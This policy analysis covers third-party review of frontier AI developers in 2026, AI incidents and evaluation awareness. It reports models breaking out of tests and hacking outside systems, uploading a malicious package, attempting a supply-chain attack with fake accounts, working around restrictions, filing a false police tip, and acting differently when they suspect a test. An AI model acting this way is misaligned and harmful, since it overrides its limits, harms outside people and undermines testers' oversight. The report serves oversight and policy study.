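METR has come closest to that kind of check. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, which argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out the argument as a series of claims. In simplified form, the main ones are:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably could not do much harm without anyone noticing.
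- The misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that runs through everything a model does, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- If such hidden misalignment did exist, Anthropic's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mostly not with its reasons. METR based this best guess mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, METR also thought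 the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An invented example shows why the reason matters as much as the conclusion. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could do catastrophic harm covertly, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail. The overall risk is

0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

If the next model has a 40% chance of being capable enough, and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1 in 50. Confidence based on a model's weak capabilities therefore has to be re-established for each new model. Confidence in alignment or safeguards might last longer, but METR did not find enough evidence to justify that confidence.

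Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessors, with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risk, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a report in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

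Anthropic can still remove confidential details. METR used its new access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, especially for anyone who worries about a race, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement, where they once had to trust Anthropic's. This is still an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a favourable answer.

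Mowshowitz reports that METR estimates a research speed-up of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. At 1.9 times, a year's research would take a little over six months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have declared that Mythos 5.2 had crossed a threshold of this kind.

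In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim.

The practice is spreading slowly. METR reviewed a pilot report from Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then took part in a trial assessment of the AI agents they use internally, which METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. These reviews depend on the companies' consent, and no official has to read or respond to the results. The auditors that companies are hiring under the White House Accord could add a second check, but they will examine internal controls more than the models.

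### The incidents of July to October 2026

Several models attacked or interfered with real organisations in 2026, mostly while somebody was testing them.

| What happened | Who brought it to light | How long disclosure took |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face | OpenAI | Less than a month |
| Claude models attacked outside systems during a partner's cybersecurity tests | Anthropic, by searching its records | Probably at least seven weeks for Mythos 5 |
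| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted against real people during British tests | AISI's security staff | Seven days after they noticed |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a police website | Anthropic | About two months to reach the police |

The Hugging Face hack took place in July, and OpenAI disclosed it the same month. On 18 August OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The company also delayed a model's release, citing a safety review. METR published its own investigation of the hack on 26 August.

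A check before release would have come too late, because the agent did the damage while it was still being tested. An inspection of the test environment might have helped, but none of the three governments routinely carries out such inspections.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model had gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Axios says the tests took place before deployment. If that means before Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, at least 51 days passed between Mythos 5's unauthorised access and the disclosure.

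Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and that Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

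People disagree about how far the false instruction excuses the models, and Anthropic's own account changed. The company wrote to Congress that the incidents were best explained by the misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from this view, according to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The first account was too generous, because when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. In Anthropic's favour, the models kept to the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done.

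Review before release had the best chance of working in this case. The attacks were in the test records, so an outside reviewer with the right to read those records could have asked about the attacks before Anthropic launched Mythos 5. New hacking tests alone would not have revealed them.

**The British tests.** On 28 July AISI's security staff saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They traced it to the unauthorised actions described earlier and published a report on 4 August. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

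In the worst case, described by AISI (2026), Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people's programs depend on). It submitted malicious code to a project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

By then both models were on the market. Developers and government testers had examined them before release, and nothing they published had warned of this behaviour. AISI found the behaviour only because it gave the models internet access, switched off some safeguards and ran long tests. Those choices also put outsiders at risk, but a safer test would have been less likely to reveal the problem. Every government that wants realistic tests of dangerous models faces this trade-off.

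AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while it improved its security, and resumed most of its testing only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute's accident therefore reduced outside testing for about two months.

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

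In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

No pre-release regime was likely to catch this. Haiku 4.5 is a small, older model that would almost certainly fall below the American cyber benchmark, and the action was too mundane to be covered by a test of catastrophic risks. Better monitoring would have helped more, and Anthropic has since deployed a filter that watches its tests in real time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that when a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets online, the filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

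A duty to report incidents could have shortened the delays, but the existing duties may not cover these cases. California's law defines reportable incidents mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a hack that injured nobody may not qualify. In Europe, lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. AISI, a public body with no duty to publish, made the fastest of the four disclosures.

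### Models that suspect a test

A pre-release test is useful only if the model behaves the same way after release. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when somebody is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Small flaws, such as a simulated tool that returns inconsistent data, can give a test away.

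The figures for Anthropic's models vary widely because researchers measure different things.

- Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.
- In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 appeared to let a belief that it was being tested affect what it did. The figures for three other recent models were between 32% and 36%.
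- A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in a British test, which AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports.

The 43% figure is based on the strictest standard. Researchers looked inside the model as well as at its answers, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice. The 96% figure includes cases in which the model raised the possibility that it was being tested and then may have carried on as usual. Because the standards differ, the three figures do not show a rise from 29% to 96% in eight months.

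Still, 96% leaves very few runs in which the model gave no sign of suspicion. If testers run 1,000 trials and see no misconduct, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of misconduct is below about 0.3%, provided the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. But if it suspects a test in 960 of those trials, and suspicion makes it behave well, only the other 40 are informative. Testers can then be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 7%.

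This is close to a worst case, because suspicion may not change the model's behaviour at all. Testers need to know whether it does, and cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the Mythos 5.2 system card barely addresses this. Anthropic reports how often the model is aware of a test but says little about whether awareness makes it behave better or worse, or by how much.

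Awareness of being tested can make a model behave better or worse. A model that thinks someone is judging its honesty has a reason to be honest, but one that thinks it is in a simulated hacking exercise may conclude that its targets are not real and attack them, as Claude did in the partner's tests. Regulators therefore cannot correct for awareness by assuming that every model is somewhat worse than it looks.

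Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. It also reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic may have made the model much better behaved, but the model may also have become better at spotting that kind of test, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

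Monitoring models in use, the obvious backup to review before release, is also getting harder. Developers often have one AI system monitor another's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in AISI's pre-release tests, many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

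Researchers have partial remedies. They can build more realistic tests. They can also edit a transcript, as Anthropic did, to change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools for measuring safety. The Institute for Security and Technology would keep tests before release but rely more on gradual launches, live monitoring and repeated authorisation of models already in use.

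Such a shift would weaken the case for making pre-market approval the main safeguard, because an approval would certify behaviour that may not last beyond the test. There would still be a case for review before release. Tests of a model's capabilities are less vulnerable than tests of its tendencies, since a model has to work out the attack to pass a hacking test, although it could still deliberately underperform. Review before release also matters for open-weight models because nobody can recall them once people have copied them, even if monitoring finds a problem.

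### Company promises as a substitute for law

In the United States, much of what outsiders know about frontier models depends on developers' voluntary promises. The best known was Anthropic's commitment, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, with the policy's third version, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

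Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whose criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces, objected that Anthropic had dropped its promise to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility, and listed costly steps it had taken for safety, including adopting strict biological safeguards and delaying Mythos.

There is a reasonable case for the change. If one careful company stops while its competitors continue, the most capable models may end up with developers who take fewer precautions. A promise that a company would probably break under pressure also gives false comfort. But the old promise to pause mattered because it was meant to hold even when keeping it was expensive. Without it, Anthropic decides whether to pause after it knows how much a pause would cost.

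Companies do still slow down, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face hack and as Anthropic has done by postponing its next training run. These decisions are evidence that a voluntary system can produce caution, but nobody outside the companies could have relied on them in advance or forced either company to keep its word.

Developers can also change the thresholds that are supposed to trigger action. Anthropic's August risk report includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Some revision is sensible, because early thresholds were guesses. But the company that writes a threshold also benefits from loosening it. METR can object in public but can't overrule Anthropic.

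State law closes part of this gap, because California can fine a large developer that breaks its published framework. But Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its scaling policy, and that it contains nothing binding on internal use. If California can enforce only the weaker document, a company can put its more ambitious promises in the other one and break them without legal consequence. Amodei again defended the arrangement on grounds of flexibility.

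### What policy can and cannot explain

Some of the changes since January 2025 follow directly from government decisions. CAISI stopped publishing its reviews because administration officials told it to. AISI lost early access in September after a White House request. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported at the time that the request had led Anthropic to refuse early access for the second time within a month. By contrast, the AI Act lets the AI Office demand information that no European body could demand before.

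The effect of repealing Biden's reporting duty is harder to assess. Anthropic has not published the compute figure for Mythos 5.2, but the model probably exceeds the old threshold and would have been covered by the duty. The government may well receive as much information today through Anthropic's promises of early access, but Anthropic has already faced one shutdown, and the government has less leverage over a developer that has made no promises.

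Test awareness would almost certainly have increased under any of the three regimes, because it increases as models become more capable. The summer's incidents mostly began with badly isolated tests, one of them run by a government. Laws could have required better isolation, but no government had such a rule to repeal in January 2025.

Company decisions fall somewhere in between. The White House's hostility to regulation may have made it easier for Anthropic to drop its pause commitment, but competition would have pushed it the same way under stricter rules. METR's new access may be partly due to the summer's bad publicity or to Anthropic's planned share sale. The public evidence doesn't show how much each of these causes mattered.

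It is also hard to measure the effects of the changes by comparing countries, because Americans, Europeans and Britons use largely the same models from the same few companies. A safety improvement made to satisfy EU regulators also reaches users in the United States. Every group of frontier developers has been affected by at least some of the changes, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with.

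Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 offer about the closest available comparison between a model that AISI did not test before release and one that it did. Anthropic released them ten weeks apart. But AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests when Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, so even with full access to that model, it could not have run the tests that had revealed the most in July.
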